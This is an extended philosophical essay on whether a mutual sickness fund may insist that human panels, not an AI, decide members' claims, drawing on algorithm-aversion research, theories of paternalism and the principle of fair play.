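Fear of human bias can be well founded. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews for technology jobs. The AI's shortlists contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more candidates from under-represented racial minorities. Its scores predicted candidates' success in the job market a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, so it is unlikely that the AI just overrated these groups. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended heavily on the candidate's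 first answer.

But automation put off some of the same people. Asking applicants to record answers without a live interviewer cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. An applicant could therefore avoid the process in which she would have been judged more favourably.

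People may choose an algorithm for reasons other than fear of bias. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistributing money, but that concern about biased decisions didn't explain this preference.

People may also want neutrality between themselves and someone close to them. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies comparing consumers who chose a recommender alone with consumers who chose one jointly. Joint choosers were less averse to algorithms because they cared more about neutrality, and they were more likely to use one when the partners had different goals. In the fund, a widow and her stepson who disagree about a funeral claim might agree on an AI, even if each would have preferred a panel for a claim of their own.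 That difference would reflect a change in circumstances rather than fickleness.

### Slow or biased panels

If Bambauer and Risch's respondents are a fair guide, about 4,600 members would want an AI if it were faster than the panels, but only 2,800 would if it were no faster. If the panels matched the AI's speed, around 1,800 members could get what they wanted while keeping human judgment, so the fund has good reason to train more panel members.

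But those 1,800 also have a good reason to leave while the panels are slow. A member who has been off sick for three months needs rent money now, even if the fund promises faster panels next year. If the fund makes such members stay, they suffer from its delays, and it faces less pressure to improve.

Bias makes this problem worse. Delay annoys almost everyone who files a claim, so most members will probably vote to fix it. Prejudice may hurt only a few, and the panels treat most of the voters well. The fund can hardly ask someone who has lost two claims to a hostile panel to wait until the majority notices. It could instead have an AI score old claims, without deciding any, and compare its scores with the panels' rulings, much as Avery and colleagues compared two sets of scores. If the panels then improved and the member still wanted an AI, the fund would know that poor service didn't fully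 explain the preference.

### Aversion and appreciation as mistakes

The legal scholars Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, judge aversion to an algorithm by how well it performs compared with people. If the algorithm generally does better, avoiding it appears to be a serious mistake, though there may be a good reason to want a human in a particular case. If nobody knows which does better, aversion may or may not be a mistake, and if people do better, it doesn't seem to be a mistake.

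Some of the causes Sunstein and Gaffe list are plainly errors, such as forgiving a human more readily than an algorithm for the same mistake, or not understanding why algorithms perform well. Others are harder to classify, such as the belief that a human being ought to decide whether someone goes to prison. Sunstein and Gaffe suspect that this belief is sometimes a rule of thumb that people haven't thought through, and they suggest showing people how much accuracy they lose by insisting on it.

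Sunstein and Gaffe also describe a desire for agency, which they point out applies to someone choosing between their own judgment and an algorithm's. People may want to decide for themselves even if they decide worse, because they see choosing as a skill that needs practice. A claimant in the fund doesn't judge their own claim, whether a panel or an AI decides it, but the membership as a whole does judge claims through the panels. The desire for agency therefore better explains why members might want to keep the panels than why any one of them would want a panel for a particular claim.

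Sunstein and Gaffe accept that appreciation can also be a mistake, but they mostly leave it aside. By their test, a member makes this mistake when they choose an AI because they believe it judges better than the panel, but it actually judges worse. Some evidence suggests that people are poor at noticing this mistake.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants first interacted with a language model that gave either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, then received its recommendations on everyday moral dilemmas. The bad adviser was as persuasive as the good one. In another experiment, recommendations with good reasons persuaded people no more than recommendations with none, although those with absurd reasons may have been less persuasive.

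Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, stopped relying on the better forecaster, an algorithm, after seeing it make mistakes. They were too harsh and Landes's participants too lenient, perhaps because errors can be measured in forecasts but not in moral advice. Errors in judging a claim about hardship are harder to measure than forecasting errors but easier than errors in moral advice.

People can also trust a machine because it has no motive to be unfair. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* proposes that people react less strongly to discrimination by algorithms because they see algorithms as less prejudiced. But an algorithm can discriminate without prejudice. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that marked down résumés that mentioned things like a women's chess club.

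People have similar lapses when they judge advice from humans. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people found intuitive health advice more credible than counterintuitive advice, whether the source was a nurse or an AI. If such habits disqualified a preference for AI, they would also disqualify much of the support for the panels.

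### When a group may discount a preference

Discounting a preference means giving it less weight when judging how strong the objection to the group's rule is. Overruling someone for their own good goes further. According to soft paternalism, this is acceptable only if the person's choice is uninformed or involuntary.

The fund may discount a preference that depends on a false belief if it has evidence against the belief and has shown it to the member. For example, a member might want the AI only because of a rumour that it approves every claim. If the member loses interest once the fund publishes the refusal rate, the fund has little objection left to answer. But if a member has seen the record and still wants the AI, that preference should get full weight. The fund cannot justifiably call anyone uninformed if it has never measured its panels' accuracy.

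It may also give less weight to a preference that changes from week to week for no apparent reason, or that comes mainly from a chatbot's flattery. It shouldn't discount a preference just because it is new, or because people would drop it if panels were faster, unless the panels have actually become faster. It should give full weight to a wish for privacy or a reasonable fear of bias.

Informing everyone could increase dissent. In the Wharton experiment, the share preferring a human was just over a quarter lower among people who had seen the advice. A similar fall among the fund's 7,500 contented members would add about 2,000 to the 2,500 who already dissent. The increase might be smaller, because liking an AI's advice is different from wanting it to rule. Members who want the panels so that the fund keeps judging for itself would have no reason to switch.

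## The objection that the group's right is paternalistic

A dissenting member may know how the AI and the panels perform, have held the same view for years, and still lose the vote at the fund's annual meeting. Such a member can accuse the fund of paternalism. The argument has three premises:

1. The fund's rule prevents a competent member from having an AI decide his or her own claim, against that member's will.
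2. The fund's reason for applying the rule is that member's own good.
3. Nobody may coerce a competent adult for that adult's own good.

If all three are true, the fund may not apply the rule to that member.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* also analyses paternalism as interference without consent, solely for the person's own good. The fund can therefore answer that it isn't interfering, that the members consent, or that it has a reason besides their own good. It could also reject premise 3 and defend paternalism.

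### The case against coercing people for their own good

Premise 3 comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own physical or moral good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first concerns consequences. Restraint is bad in itself, so anyone proposing it has to justify it. People know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care more about them, so outsiders will usually interfere in the wrong way and do more harm than good. Dworkin points out that this supports only a presumption against paternalism, because outsiders are sometimes right. The second argument is that choosing has value whether or not the person chooses wisely. Mill wrote that a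 person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode".

Both arguments support the dissenting member. She knows better than the fund whether she could bear to have a neighbour read about her miscarriage. And even if the AI judged her claim slightly worse than the panel would, she would still lose something by having no say in the choice between them.

Joel Feinberg, whose work Arneson examines in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, limited the principle against paternalism to choices that are voluntary enough. He rejected hard paternalism, which protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices, but accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that aren't voluntary enough. Duress, factual mistakes, strong emotion and lack of thought all make a choice less voluntary. A choice that risks grave and irreversible harm has to be more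 voluntary than one that risks little.

By Feinberg's standard, the fund could question a member's request for an AI decision if she made it two days after her husband's death, especially if she couldn't appeal the decision. It would have less reason to question the same request about a dental bill. Dworkin suggests that rational people, knowing they may one day be too distressed to think clearly, would accept an enforced delay before a suicide attempt but not an absolute ban. The fund could likewise ask a grieving member to wait a week. But it couldn't use soft paternalism to justify refusing all 2,500 dissenting members, because some people want an AI after seeing how it performs and thinking the matter over.

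Arneson thinks Feinberg was still too strict. He calls it fanaticism to rule out paternalism even when interference would frustrate someone's wishes only slightly and do that person enormous good. A law requiring seat belts and a theocracy that dictates every detail of life both interfere with people for their own good, but to very different degrees.

Arneson's point doesn't help the fund's case. If the fund's AI judges claims about as well as the panels, sending a member to a panel does her little good, and if the AI judges better, sending her to a panel harms her. The dissenting member can therefore rely on a presumption against paternalism rather than Mill's absolute ban, because the fund has no benefit large enough to outweigh that presumption.

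### Declining to offer a service

The fund might deny premise 1 by arguing that it coerces nobody and simply doesn't offer AI decisions. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a basic car insurance plan leaves out a $1,000 deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) because the people who would choose it could least afford it. The motive is paternalistic, but he doesn't count the omission as interference with anyone's liberty. A fund that has no AI and doesn't want to buy one is much like that insurer.

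A group right goes further, because it puts other people under a duty. If a software company offered to decide the 2,500 claims for free and the fund's managers were happy to accept, the rule would still forbid it. Mill argued that a ban on selling something restricts the buyer's liberty, and Feinberg agreed, as Grill (2018) recounts in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*. By the same reasoning, a rule that stops a supplier from offering AI decisions interferes with the members who want them.

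Dworkin calls paternalism "pure" when it restricts only the people it is meant to benefit, as a seat belt law does, and "impure" when it also restricts others. A ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers, who could protect themselves by not smoking. The European Union's ban on letting software suspend couriers' accounts restricts platforms, so it could be impure paternalism too. It is paternalistic towards a courier who would prefer the software if it is meant to benefit that courier, but not if it is meant to protect other couriers.

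### Protecting a member's own judgment

Perhaps the fund wants to protect its members' independence of mind rather than their money or comfort. It might worry that people who let machines decide will forget how to judge for themselves.

This is still a concern for the member's own good. In his encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012), Grill includes a person's autonomy and future liberty among the goods that a paternalist may try to promote. Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose for themselves can be paternalistic, since some people would rather not choose. Someone who hires a professional to manage her savings has made a decision about how to run her life, and overruling it to protect her independence seems inconsistent with respecting that independence. Also, a dissenting member whose claim goes to a panel gets no more practice at judging than one whose claim goes to an AI.

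The concern would have more force if the member were giving up all future choice. Mill made an exception to his principle for people who want to sell themselves into slavery, and Dworkin thinks people would most readily accept paternalism that preserves their ability to make and carry out their own decisions. Mill's exception might cover a contract that hands all of a person's decisions to an AI for life. But a member who lets an AI decide this year's dental claim can go back to a panel next year, as long as the fund still has panels.

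### Protecting the other members

If the fund requires panel decisions for the sake of the 7,500 members who want the panels to survive, it has a better answer, because premise 2 is then false. Grill describes interfering with one person to benefit another as the standard contrast to paternalism, and gives preventing assault as an example.

A group can easily claim this motive without having it. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets partly because injured riders might need public support, reasoning that Dworkin found very dubious. Almost anything a person does has some effect on others, and Feinberg (1971) noted in *Legal Paternalism* that if no conduct were mainly a person's own concern, every paternalistic restriction could pass as protection for somebody else. The fund's members could test their motives by asking whether they would keep the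 rule if AI decisions had no effect on the panels. Anyone who says yes has some other reason for supporting it.

Even if the motive is genuine, it isn't obvious that a dissenting member harms anyone. She only stops bringing the panels her claim, which is one of 10,000. Mill thought that compelling people to help others needed more justification than stopping them from doing harm. He allowed it in some cases, such as giving evidence in court or doing a fair share of the joint work that protects everyone. The fund is asking for a contribution of this sort, so it has to show that fairness requires dissenting members to make one.

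The fund may also hope to benefit the dissenting members themselves, since they too belong to an organisation that can judge its own affairs. An example of Grill's suggests that this needn't be paternalistic. In it, A is trying to hit B, B is trying to hit C, and C is trying to hit A, until someone separates them. Each loses the chance to hit someone and avoids being hit, but none of them benefits from the restriction on himself. A, for example, avoids being hit because C is restrained.

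The fund's rule works in nearly the same way. One member's claim provides a ten-thousandth of the panels' yearly practice, so almost everything she gains from skilled panels comes from the other 9,999 claims. If the fund makes her use a panel to keep the panels going for everyone, the rule isn't paternalistic towards her, even though she also benefits.

Grill makes an exception for people who want to go without protection. Some people are committed to defending themselves, and protecting them from others against their will is paternalistic because the risk is part of the independence they want. A member might similarly want to rely on the AI without a human panel as a backup. The fund could still require her claim for the sake of the other members, but not to give her protection she has rejected.

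### The argument from working hours

Mill discussed a different kind of compulsion in *Principles of Political Economy*. Suppose factory workers could earn about as much in nine hours as they now earn in ten, provided they all stopped at nine. Each worker would still gain by working the tenth hour while the others went home. If enough of them did so, everyone would end up back at ten hours for no more pay than before. A law limiting the working day would give the workers what they themselves wanted but couldn't get separately.

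Dworkin makes the same argument about a forty-hour week. He says compulsion is not paternalistic in that case because it is the only feasible way to achieve a benefit that everyone concerned recognises.

Some dissenting members are in the workers' position, but others aren't. Suppose the panels would collapse without the rule, and that three dissenting members each value having an AI decide the claim 4 points more than having a panel decide it. The three differ in how much they value having working panels in the fund. The numbers are invented.

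| Dissenting member | Value of working panels | Everyone must use panels | Nobody must use panels | Only this member is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former panel member | 10 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Occasional volunteer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Member who joined for the low fees | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The former panel member would most like to be the only person exempt from the rule, but she prefers a rule that binds everyone (10 points) to no rule (4 points). Enforcing the rule on her gives effect to her own judgment, as the law does for Mill's workers.

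The occasional volunteer agrees that the panels are good but thinks the rule's burden on him outweighs their value. He resembles Dworkin's motorcyclist, who values his safety but cares more about riding without a helmet. The third member sees no benefit in the panels. The working-hours argument fails for both of them because they judge that they would be better off without the rule, so the fund can't claim to be carrying out their judgment. If the fund insists that the rule is good for them anyway, it is being paternalistic. If it says that the rule is good for others, it is again defending the rule as protection for the other members, and it no longer needs the comparison with working hours.

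The example also favors the fund by assuming that the panels would collapse. Mill accepted that if a large majority kept to nine hours voluntarily, letting the rest work longer would harm nobody, and he thought this was the best outcome. He worried only that too many people would choose the longer day for the shorter one to last. The fund already has a large majority of willing members. Even in the former panel member's case, it would have to show that exemptions would spread far enough to endanger the panels.

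### The willing majority view

In the 1980s, Arneson, Dworkin and Feinberg all concluded that a rule need not be paternalistic even when some of the people it restricts reject it. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (Grill 2009) sets out their arguments.

Arneson considered a law against duelling. A man might prefer never to be challenged, even though he would accept a challenge rather than lose his honour. Arneson argued that a ban passed because people have this preference is not paternalistic, even if a few people still want to duel. Dworkin considered adding fluoride to drinking water, which most residents may want for the sake of their teeth while a minority objects. He held that this isn't paternalistic either, because it restricts the minority to serve the majority's wish to promote its own welfare. Feinberg agreed, but added that such a rule could still be unfair or unwise.

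What Grill calls the willing majority view covers rules that restrict and benefit every member of a group. On this view, such a rule is not paternalistic if a majority consents and the reason for the rule is to benefit that majority, though it may be unfair to those who object. Three quarters of the fund's members support the panels, so the fund seems to meet these conditions easily.

Grill finds the 50% line arbitrary. The fund's rule would not be paternalistic with 5,001 supporters but might be with 4,999, though nothing would have changed for any dissenting member. A headcount also leaves out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Grill imagines a ban on a rare and dangerous drug. The majority welcomes the ban because it slightly lowers their tiny risk of coming across the drug. A minority who are likely to abuse the drug oppose the ban, though it greatly reduces the danger to them.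 On plausible versions of the willing majority view, the ban isn't paternalistic, even though most of its benefit goes to people who oppose it.

In his 2009 paper, Grill compares two groups of warriors to show how much the stakes matter. In Sparta, 81% welcome a ban on lounging in the courtyard because they like its spirit, although they would gain little or nothing from it. The other 19% can't endure the training without their afternoons together there. In Athens, 81% long for a courtyard where they can talk, and 19% object on principle to building one, although it would barely affect them. Grill thinks the Athenians can be said to consent as a group and the Spartans can't, even though the percentages are the same. The fund would be more like Sparta if most supporters of the panels preferred them only mildly, while many dissenting members had suffered from hostile ones.

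The supporters' motives are a further problem for the willing majority view. Suppose 3,000 of the 7,500 supporters don't mind who decides their own claims and vote for the panels only because they think the dissenting members are foolish to trust a machine. They are voting to impose the panels on those members for their own good. As Grill points out, the view would still count these voters in the majority that makes the rule non-paternalistic.

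If the 3,000 are counted as opponents, only the 4,500 members who support the rule for reasons of their own are in favour, which is 45% of the fund. If the 3,000 are left out of the count, there are 4,500 supporters and 2,500 dissenters, or 64% in favour. Grill considers several such ways of counting and leaves open which is best. They can give different results, so the fund's 75% support doesn't settle the matter.

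Grill also objects that the willing majority view ignores the minority's liberty. Arneson and Feinberg accept that a non-paternalistic rule may be unfair, but they don't treat restricting people against their will as a problem in itself. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Grill quotes, similarly objects to calling workplace safety rules non-paternalistic because a majority voted for them. Libertarians see the minority's autonomy as a right that no majority can simply set aside.

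### One rule, different members

Grill proposes asking whether a rule is paternalistic toward each person it affects, rather than whether the rule as a whole is paternalistic. For example, product safety laws prevent people from buying dangerous chainsaws. Most customers are glad of this, so the state isn't treating them paternalistically. But it is treating the libertarian customer paternalistically, because he wants the cheaper saw and accepts the danger.

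Feinberg had considered this approach and dismissed it as making the concept needlessly relative. It suits the fund well, though. Thousands of members may have voted for the rule for thousands of different reasons, and there is no obvious way to combine these into a single motive. Grill's approach makes that unnecessary, since it looks at each reason for restricting each member:

| Member | Reason for applying the rule to this member | Is it paternalistic? |
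|---|---|---|
| Content with the panels | Any | No, because the member consents |
| Wants an AI decision but prefers a rule for everyone to no rule | Preserving panels that the member also values | No |
| Thinks the rule costs more than the panels are worth | Preserving the panels for other members | No, but the member bears a cost for others |
| Competent and opposed to the rule | Protecting the member from the AI's mistakes, or from losing independence of mind | Yes |

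The member who joined for the low fees belongs in both of the last two rows if the fund gives both reasons. The paternalism objection then removes only the paternalistic reason, and the fund has to see whether the other reason is strong enough on its own. According to Grill's 2012 article, the benefits of such a rule to those who consent must be large enough to justify restricting those who don't.

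A rule can also restrict people it was never meant to benefit. In one of Grill's examples, someone removes the sleeping pills from a shared home because one resident is suicidal. This is paternalistic towards that resident. The other resident, who sometimes has trouble sleeping, suffers what Grill calls collateral damage. The fund would do something similar if it banned AI decisions for everyone because a few lonely members believed whatever a flattering chatbot told them. It would treat those few paternalistically, perhaps justifiably if their choices weren't voluntary enough. The other members who prefer AI decisions would lose that option because of other people's weaknesses.

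### Claims and disputes

The decisions discussed so far have each concerned one member, but in a dispute, one party's choice of judge also binds the other. Suppose two sisters disagree about which of them paid for their mother's funeral and should receive the fund's grant. One wants an AI to decide and the other wants a panel. Whichever the fund chooses, one sister will have a judge she didn't want.

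If the fund refuses one sister an AI decision because the other wants a human panel, it isn't being paternalistic, since it isn't acting for the good of the sister it refuses. But it wouldn't be paternalistic to refuse the panel for the sake of the sister who wants an AI, either. The fund therefore needs a reason other than avoiding paternalism to make panels the default.

If both sisters want the AI, neither is imposing it on the other. Their case then resembles another of Grill's examples, in which two supporters of rival clubs want to fight each other. The risk of injury is part of what they want, so keeping them apart for their own good is paternalistic towards both. Sisters who want a neutral machine, and accept that it may make mistakes, could also object to paternalism if the fund sent them to a panel for their own good.

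But each sister might want the AI only because she expects it to be harsh on the other, and accept the risk that it will be harsh on her too. The sisters would then be more like the three people who want to punch each other, and on Grill's account, protecting each sister from what the other wants would not be paternalistic.

Many decisions that seem to concern one person also affect others. Two applicants may be competing for one job, and granting bail affects the public as well as the defendant. A group that insists on human judgment in such cases can often cite other people's interests. This is much harder for a routine dental bill that the fund can easily afford, so a charge of paternalism is most likely to succeed there.

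### Which versions of the right survive

The objection defeats any version of the group right that is justified by the dissenting member's own good. The fund can't refuse a competent member an AI decision because it thinks the AI will judge her badly, or because it wants to keep her mind independent. It also can't argue that, as a member, she has an interest in a panel hearing regardless of what she personally prefers. The corporate conception of group rights allows that argument, but the argument still imposes on her a good that she rejects.

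The fund may still give her information or, if she is in no state to decide, ask her to wait. Even where Dworkin accepts paternalistic laws, he requires the authorities to prove the harm they want to prevent and to use an alternative that doesn't restrict liberty if one exists, however expensive or inconvenient. A fund that worries about members trusting the AI too much could instead publish the error rates of the AI and the panels, which would cost little.

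Versions of the group's right that rest on someone else's good avoid this objection. On the corporate conception, the fund could appeal to its own good as an organisation, if it can persuade sceptics such as Narveson that it has one. On the collective conception, it could appeal to the good of the members who want working panels, including the dissenters who prefer a rule for everyone to no rule.

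Avoiding paternalism is not enough to justify either version. The fund still has to show that AI decisions would damage the panels seriously enough to outweigh what the dissenting members lose by staying. This may be difficult, because the panels would still hear 7,500 claims a year even if all 2,500 dissenting members left.

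## Accuracy lost by dissenters and what fairness can ask of them

When the fund makes a dissenting member use a panel for other members' sake, she may get a worse decision than the AI would have given her. Besides objecting to the interference, she can then argue that she has a claim to the more accurate decision, and that the fund denies it to her to give other people something they want.

### The case for a better decision

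Huq provides much of the argument for such a claim. He notes that American courts require a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare across many cases, but don't promise anyone a correct result. By that standard, nobody can demand a human decision-maker on grounds of accuracy when a machine would make fewer errors overall. Huq cites Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), who estimated that machine-led decisions about releasing people accused of domestic violence could cut the rate of repeat offending from 20% to 10%.

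He also doubts that a human hearing is more dignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes, discuss their faults in public and rule against them out of dislike. The fund's panels use neighbours instead of strangers, which some members would find worse.

Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The tool must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet the common standards of its industry. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 70%. Huq adds that lawyers still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of the tool.

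This right mainly protects people whom a machine already judges. The dissenting members want a machine where an institution uses humans, and the right doesn't clearly entitle them to one. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese comes closer to their position in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He reads Huq as defending a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, and predicts that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. One of his examples is eBay's automated dispute-resolution tool, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But a right to the better decision supports the dissenting members only while the AI is better than the panels.

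Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed in all its aims, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. He explores human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead of a general right to have a person take part in each decision. The fund's members could, for instance, write the criteria for hardship, hear appeals and audit the AI's results. That might satisfy many dissenting members. However, accuracy and dignity matter to the person facing the decision, whereas the fund wants its members to stay practised at judging. They would probably get less practice from audits than from deciding claims.

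The lawyer Zoe McCallum argued for AI judges in a conference debate, which Inforrm published in November 2026 as *I would rather be judged by a robot*. She was speaking for one side, so the views may not be her own. She said an AI judge could be more consistent than a human because it could draw on every earlier case. She said it could also become better at assessing witnesses, give reasons closer to its actual reasoning, and work faster. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some people were waiting three to five years for a trial. She answered the objection that AI is biased by saying that the share of judges who are Black had risen only from 1.4% to 1.6% in ten years.

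Her point about speed is the strongest, because the backlog already exists, while several of the other advantages are things she expects AI to achieve. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an AI that misreads one kind of medical note may misread it in every claim. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a short reply to the speech, accepts that humans are more biased but argues that they sense nuances they can't put into words. If that makes their decisions better, the panels should make fewer errors, at least where somebody can check the answer. The fund can't find out unless it measures its panels' errors. McCallum said that a machine's error rate is at least published, while human judges publish their findings of fact without one.

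### The cost in wrong decisions

Suppose the fund has tested its panels and the AI, and found that the panels err in 14% of claims and the AI in 10%. The dissenting members file 2,500 claims a year, so the panels get 350 of them wrong (2,500 × 0.14) and the AI would get 250 wrong (2,500 × 0.10). Keeping these members with the panels therefore means 100 more wrong decisions a year.

This averages one extra wrong decision per member every 25 years. A wrong decision may matter little if it concerns a dental bill, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs the money for rent. The other 7,500 members also get 300 more wrong decisions a year than they would with the AI, but they accept that risk in return for panels they want.

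The cost depends on how good the AI is:

| AI's error rate | Dissenting members' claims the AI would get wrong | Extra wrong decisions if panels (14%) decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 | 225 |
| 10% | 250 | 100 |
| 14% | 350 | 0 |
| 16% | 400 | −50 |

If the AI is no more accurate than the panels, the dissenting members lose no accuracy, though they may still lose speed, privacy and a say in who judges them. If the AI errs in 16% of claims, the panels spare them 50 wrong decisions a year. Overriding competent members for that reason would be paternalistic, but they could no longer argue that the AI would decide better. AI is improving quickly, so the accuracy dissenters lose is more likely to rise than fall. A fund that adopted its rule when the AI and the panels were equally accurate would have to justify it again if the AI's error rate fell to 5%.

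The total of 100 doesn't show who loses. A wrong decision may refuse a valid claim or pay an invalid one, and only the refusal harms the claimant. If all the panels' extra errors were payments of invalid claims, the dissenting members would gain from them at the whole fund's expense.

The AI's errors could also fall on different people than the panels' errors do. Suppose 250 of the 2,500 claims involve rare illnesses, and the AI gets 28% of those wrong but only 8% of the other 2,250. It makes 70 errors on the rare illnesses and 180 on the rest, which is still 10% overall. Panels that get 14% of each kind wrong make 35 errors on the rare illnesses and 315 on the rest. The AI would make 100 fewer errors in total but twice as many on rare illnesses. Huq treats uneven errors between social groups as a problem of equity rather than accuracy. He doesn't think returning the decisions to humans solves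 it, because their errors can be just as uneven and more numerous.

All these figures assume that the fund can tell when a decision is wrong. Someone can check whether an invoice is genuine, but whether a family has suffered hardship depends partly on what the members think hardship is. Huq considered machines unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, but he was writing in 2020 about tools that learn to predict a specified outcome. Language models can apply a loosely worded standard, though they may not apply it as a person would. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. In a hardship claim, some members would call that impartial and others would say the AI had ignored something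 important. The comparison between 14% and 10% is therefore most reliable for claims that depend on checkable facts.

### The principle of fair play

The fund may answer that members who benefit from the panels should help to support them, even if doing so leaves those members somewhat worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* finds an early version of this argument in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates suggests that escaping his sentence would be free-riding on the citizens who obey the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955, arguing that people who restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited.

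Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, compares Hart's version with a fuller one that John Rawls published in 1964. Rawls's principle applies under four conditions:

1. The scheme is just and benefits its participants.
2. It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
3. Cooperating requires some sacrifice or restricts people's liberty.
4. A person could share in the benefits without cooperating.

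Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme then has a duty to do their part.

Condition 2 is a problem for the fund, because its panels may work well with only 7,500 claims. Simmons thinks the condition is unnecessary. He imagines a neighbourhood that protects its water pressure by banning lawn-watering in the evening, although half the residents could water their lawns without lowering the pressure. He thinks a participant who ignores this inefficient plan still takes unfair advantage of the others. Simmons is answering the philosopher M. B. E. Smith, who held that breaking such a rule is unfair only if it denies somebody else a benefit. If Smith is right, the fund has to show that exemptions would weaken the panels. If Simmons is right, a member who has accepted the benefits may owe the panels her claim even if they could do without it, though she can still ask why the fund chose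 such a wasteful rule.

Robert Nozick attacked the whole principle in 1974. In one example, 364 of your neighbours set up a public address system, and each spends a day entertaining the neighbourhood. You have enjoyed listening, but when your turn comes you would rather not give up a day. Nozick thought you had no obligation to give one up. He argued that people can't give someone a benefit and then demand something in return, whether they act alone or as a group. He also pointed out that everyone would have to give a whole day, even though other neighbours might enjoy the broadcasts far more than you do.

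### Members who never wanted the panels

The member who joined for the low fees denies that collective human judgment is a good at all. Her position resembles that of Nozick's listener. Other members value the panels and want her to contribute, pointing out that she benefits too.

Simmons thinks Nozick overlooked the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you cleverer, you have received a benefit but haven't accepted it. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. In Simmons's example, Jones opposes his neighbours' plan to dig a well and refuses to pay for it, but once the well is working, he takes water home every night. Simmons thinks Jones now has an obligation to do his share, even though he never consented to the scheme.

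Simmons also separates open benefits, which people can avoid only at considerable inconvenience, from readily available ones, which they have to seek out. Police patrols are an open benefit, while a special police watch on your house when you are away is a readily available one. It is much easier to show that someone has accepted a readily available benefit than an open one.

The panels provide both kinds of benefit. Belonging to a fund that can judge for itself is an open benefit, because a member can escape it only by leaving. A member who denies its value doesn't accept it just by paying her fees and filing claims, so on Simmons's account she owes nothing for it. But if the fund lets her use the AI, and she appeals to a panel after the AI refuses her claim, she is like Jones at the well. She may still deny that human judgment is a good, but she has sought out a service that other members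 maintain.

Even then, she might not have to bring all her claims to the panels. Simmons thinks a person's fair share of the burden should be proportionate to the benefit they receive. In Nozick's neighbourhood example, someone who gets little from the broadcasts might owe an hour, while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half. Likewise, a member who uses the panels only for appeals would owe less than one who relies on them every year.

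The fund might reply that she agreed to its rules when she joined. If she did, it can appeal to her consent and doesn't need the principle of fair play, which is meant to explain why people like Jones have obligations they never agreed to.

### Goods that everyone needs

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that some benefits create obligations even for people who merely receive them. He thinks Nozick's counterexamples are persuasive because the benefits in them, clean streets and neighbourhood broadcasts, are worth so little. In Klosko's own example, the people of a small territory introduce compulsory military service because neighbouring rulers threaten to massacre them. One inhabitant would rather go about his business. He never asked for protection and can't avoid receiving it, but Klosko thinks he plainly has an obligation to serve, although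 a strong enough reason, such as a conscientious objection, might override it.

Klosko calls such goods presumptive, because everyone needs them for an acceptable life, whatever else they want. His examples include physical security and protection from a hostile environment. A presumptive good creates an obligation only if it is worth the burden on those who provide it and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. Goods people could do without are discretionary, and a group can't oblige an unwilling person to support a scheme that provides only discretionary goods.

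The fund's panels look discretionary, because many people lead acceptable lives with an ordinary insurer and no say in how it judges claims. A sick member needs the fund to pay her valid claim, but she doesn't need other members to approve it. A country has a stronger case for keeping judges, since nobody can live well without working courts. Even so, people need those courts to judge competently, and an AI might do that. Keeping humans able to judge becomes essential if the AI might fail or its operator might withdraw it, and nobody else could take over.

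Klosko does allow one extension, in which a scheme that already provides presumptive goods may also require people to support discretionary ones, as long as the whole package is still fair and worth the burden to them. The fund could argue that its sickness payments are essential and that the panels are part of the package. But Klosko's argument relies on the difficulty of separating one burden from the rest, and he makes an exception for particular tasks, such as manual labour, whose burden is easy to identify. The burden of a panel hearing is also easy to identify, because the fund could pay the same claims after an AI decision and can count the extra errors its panels make.

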